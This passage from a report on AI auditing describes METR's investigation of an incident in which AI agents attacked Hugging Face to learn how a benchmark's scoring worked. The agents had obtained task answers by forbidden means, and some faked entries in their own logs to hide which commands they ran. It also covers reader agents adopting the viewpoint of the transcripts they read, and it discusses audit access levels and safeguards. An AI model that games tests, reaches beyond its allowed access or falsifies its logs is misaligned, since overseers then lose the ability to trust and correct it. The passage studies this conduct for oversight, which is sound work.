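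Instead, they had records of more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. These records supported findings that querying could not have produced. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the benchmark's scoring program worked. Many had already obtained the answers to their tasks by forbidden means, and expected the program to check how they had got them. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never implemented such a check.

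The quality of the evidence depended on how OpenAI selected it. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts found by searching for signs of intrusion. For the third, it ran a simple search for every agent that had used the main message board, which produced 1,196. To test whether the set was complete, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that they had the agents behind well over 95% of the activity. A sample of 100 can just about support that, since by the rule of three, even finding the agent behind every message could leave up to 3% unaccounted for.

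About 7% of the transcripts also contained an entry that an agent had faked to show one command when another had run. All the fakes METR found were small experiments and easy to spot, but it could not rule out less obvious ones. An employer that lets agents write to their own logs could have the same problem.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in METR's private version, and withheld some details of how the main model was trained. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to the report's conclusions. METR took no payment, but it used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. It also acknowledges that, while drafting, it kept in mind that a report could discourage companies from inviting investigators again.

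The result is good evidence of what the agents did during one week, but it is not an audit. The investigators had no criteria to judge OpenAI against, and the terms excluded the subjects an auditor would care about most, including whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, whether its own investigation was sound, and how training had produced the behaviour. Being able to query the main model would have helped with the last of these. For example, they could have checked whether agents with solvable tasks were less willing to join in.

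### More evidence than people can read

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens (pieces of text) long, so the investigators had AI agents read most of them. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, containing errors that the investigators sometimes took a long time to notice. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as about 5% of the attackers.

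*White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (Yoo, 2026) tested how a language model uses internal evidence when it writes an audit report. The model had to identify the issues in 60 passages from AI laws and policies and cite evidence for each finding. It wrote a report on each passage with each of ten versions of the evidence, which gave 600 reports. Some versions contained notes on the passage. Others contained data on the internal activity of a second model as it processed the passage, with labels in plain language. In a control version, the internal data came from a different passage. Human reviewers scored the reports from four of the ten versions from 1 to 5.

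| Evidence supplied | Citations per report | Correctness | Claims tied to the passage | Misuse of evidence (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes on the passage | 3.87 | 4.68 | 4.52 | 1.00 |
| Internal data | 10.13 | 4.60 | 3.25 | 2.50 |

With internal data, the model cited far more evidence but tied its claims to the passage less well. It cited almost as much evidence, 9.65 items per report, when the data came from a different passage. Of the 60 reports written with this mismatched data, 39 had mostly correct findings but badly misused the evidence, and only 3 of those 39 included a warning that the evidence was weak. Reports based on both the notes and the internal data were slightly more useful than those based on the notes alone, but misused evidence more.

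Internal data had little chance to help in Yoo's task, because the correct answer was in the passage. The model that wrote the reports also had only 7 billion parameters, and a current one might do better. Yoo's control is still worth copying when an auditor uses AI to analyse a vendor's files. The auditor could add files from an unrelated product and check whether the analysis cites them.

### Why companies refuse, and how they could share safely

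Developers cite trade secrets, privacy and security as their main reasons for limiting access, and each is a reasonable concern. Goyal and colleagues point out that people have used even black-box access to extract training data and to copy a model's abilities into a cheaper one. If an auditor leaked the parameters of a powerful model, anyone who obtained them could run it without its safeguards. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds that privacy law and export controls can restrict what a company may show to whom.

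Casper and colleagues reply that developers already accept a similar risk from their own staff, since companies regularly recruit researchers from their competitors. They describe technical, physical and legal protections. On the technical side, a developer can let auditors run tests on a model's internals remotely without letting them copy the parameters. It could also give them a mock version to develop their tests on, then run the finished tests on the real model. Such a service is hard to design because some harmless-looking results, such as certain products of parameters and internal activity, could let an auditor reconstruct the parameters. Physical protection involves auditors working in a secure room at the developer's offices, as international inspectors do at nuclear sites. Legal protections include confidentiality agreements and penalties for breaking them.

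Auditors also have secrets to protect, such as test questions that a developer could train its next model to answer. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) therefore argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that both sides need privacy. A secure enclave (also called a trusted execution environment) could provide this by running the auditor's test on the developer's model without revealing either to the other side. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this on Nvidia chips, but only with small systems that were not in commercial use.

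In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said they would welcome embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. A letter backed by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, set conditions for this, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) found that both companies had sought significant control over publication. People familiar with the talks told Reuters that the companies feared evaluators would take secrets to rivals. The parties were discussing whether employees should watch the evaluators, and whether to bar evaluators from working at two companies at once.

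A ban on working for two companies at once seems a reasonable way to protect trade secrets. Having employees watch is more troubling, because staff may speak less freely to an evaluator with a colleague in the room. Publication is the hardest issue to settle, since a fact that reveals how risky a model is may also be a trade secret. The companies also choose their evaluators, so an evaluator who publishes something unwelcome might not be invited back. Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a few embedded evaluators with a lot of access and many outside auditors with more independence but less access.

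### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit report need to know how much access the auditors had. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of leading developers.

| Level | Time and access | Could detect | Would miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, some documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Gaps between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
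| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some internals, samples of logs, decision records, interviews across the company | Sloppy practice and selective reporting of test results | Undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years; white-box access to all models, authority to examine anything | Most concealment | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
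| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

When the proposal was published in January 2026, AAL-1 was the highest level anyone had achieved. The proposal forecast that AAL-2 would become feasible by mid-2026 and the top two levels in 2027 at the earliest, if companies and governments invested heavily. According to the proposal, AAL-1 would not count as an audit in some other fields. The cost estimates are very rough.

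The scale is useful mainly because auditors who use it must state what they could have missed. METR's investigation doesn't fit the scale neatly. Its six days were less than AAL-1 allows for, but the investigators saw fuller records of one incident than an AAL-1 auditor would normally get.

Under the proposal, auditors would draw adverse inferences if a company refused access without a good reason, meaning they would treat the refusal as a sign that the missing evidence is unfavourable. That goes further than normal practice in financial auditing, where a lack of evidence usually leads to a qualified opinion or a disclaimer. A strict rule would discourage refusals, but it could also penalise a company that has legitimate secrets, so the proposal includes arbitration.

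### An employer with no internals to offer

The imaginary employer can give an auditor access to its own files but not to the model's internals. If the vendor rents the model from a larger developer, the vendor can't give that access either. White-box access would then require the consent of the developer, with which the employer has no contract. If the model is open-weight, an auditor could download it, but the copy would lack any further training or standing instructions the vendor had added.

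The audit would also be disproportionately expensive for one employer. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that an audit at the lowest level would cost $300,000 to $600,000, or $15 to $30 for each of the employer's 20,000 applications a year. Those figures are for audits of leading developers, and an audit of a CV-screening vendor should cost less. It would still make more sense for the vendor to commission one audit and share the report with all its customers. Split among 500 customers, even $600,000 would be $1,200 each. Each customer would then need a smaller audit of the parts it controls.

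For most of the employer's questions, the vendor's records would probably be more useful than the model's parameters. The auditor can already measure the gap between men and women from the employer's log, and can test for a penalty on career breaks with matched CVs. The auditor lacks the text of the vendor's standing instructions, the dates on which the vendor changed the model, and the full results of its bias tests, including unfavourable ones. An hour with the engineer who ran those tests would also help. The vendor could provide all this under a confidentiality agreement without exposing the model. The employer should ask for it before signing the contract, when the vendor has most reason to agree. If the vendor refuses, the auditor can still give an opinion on the pass rates, but may have to disclaim one on whether the vendor tested its tool properly.
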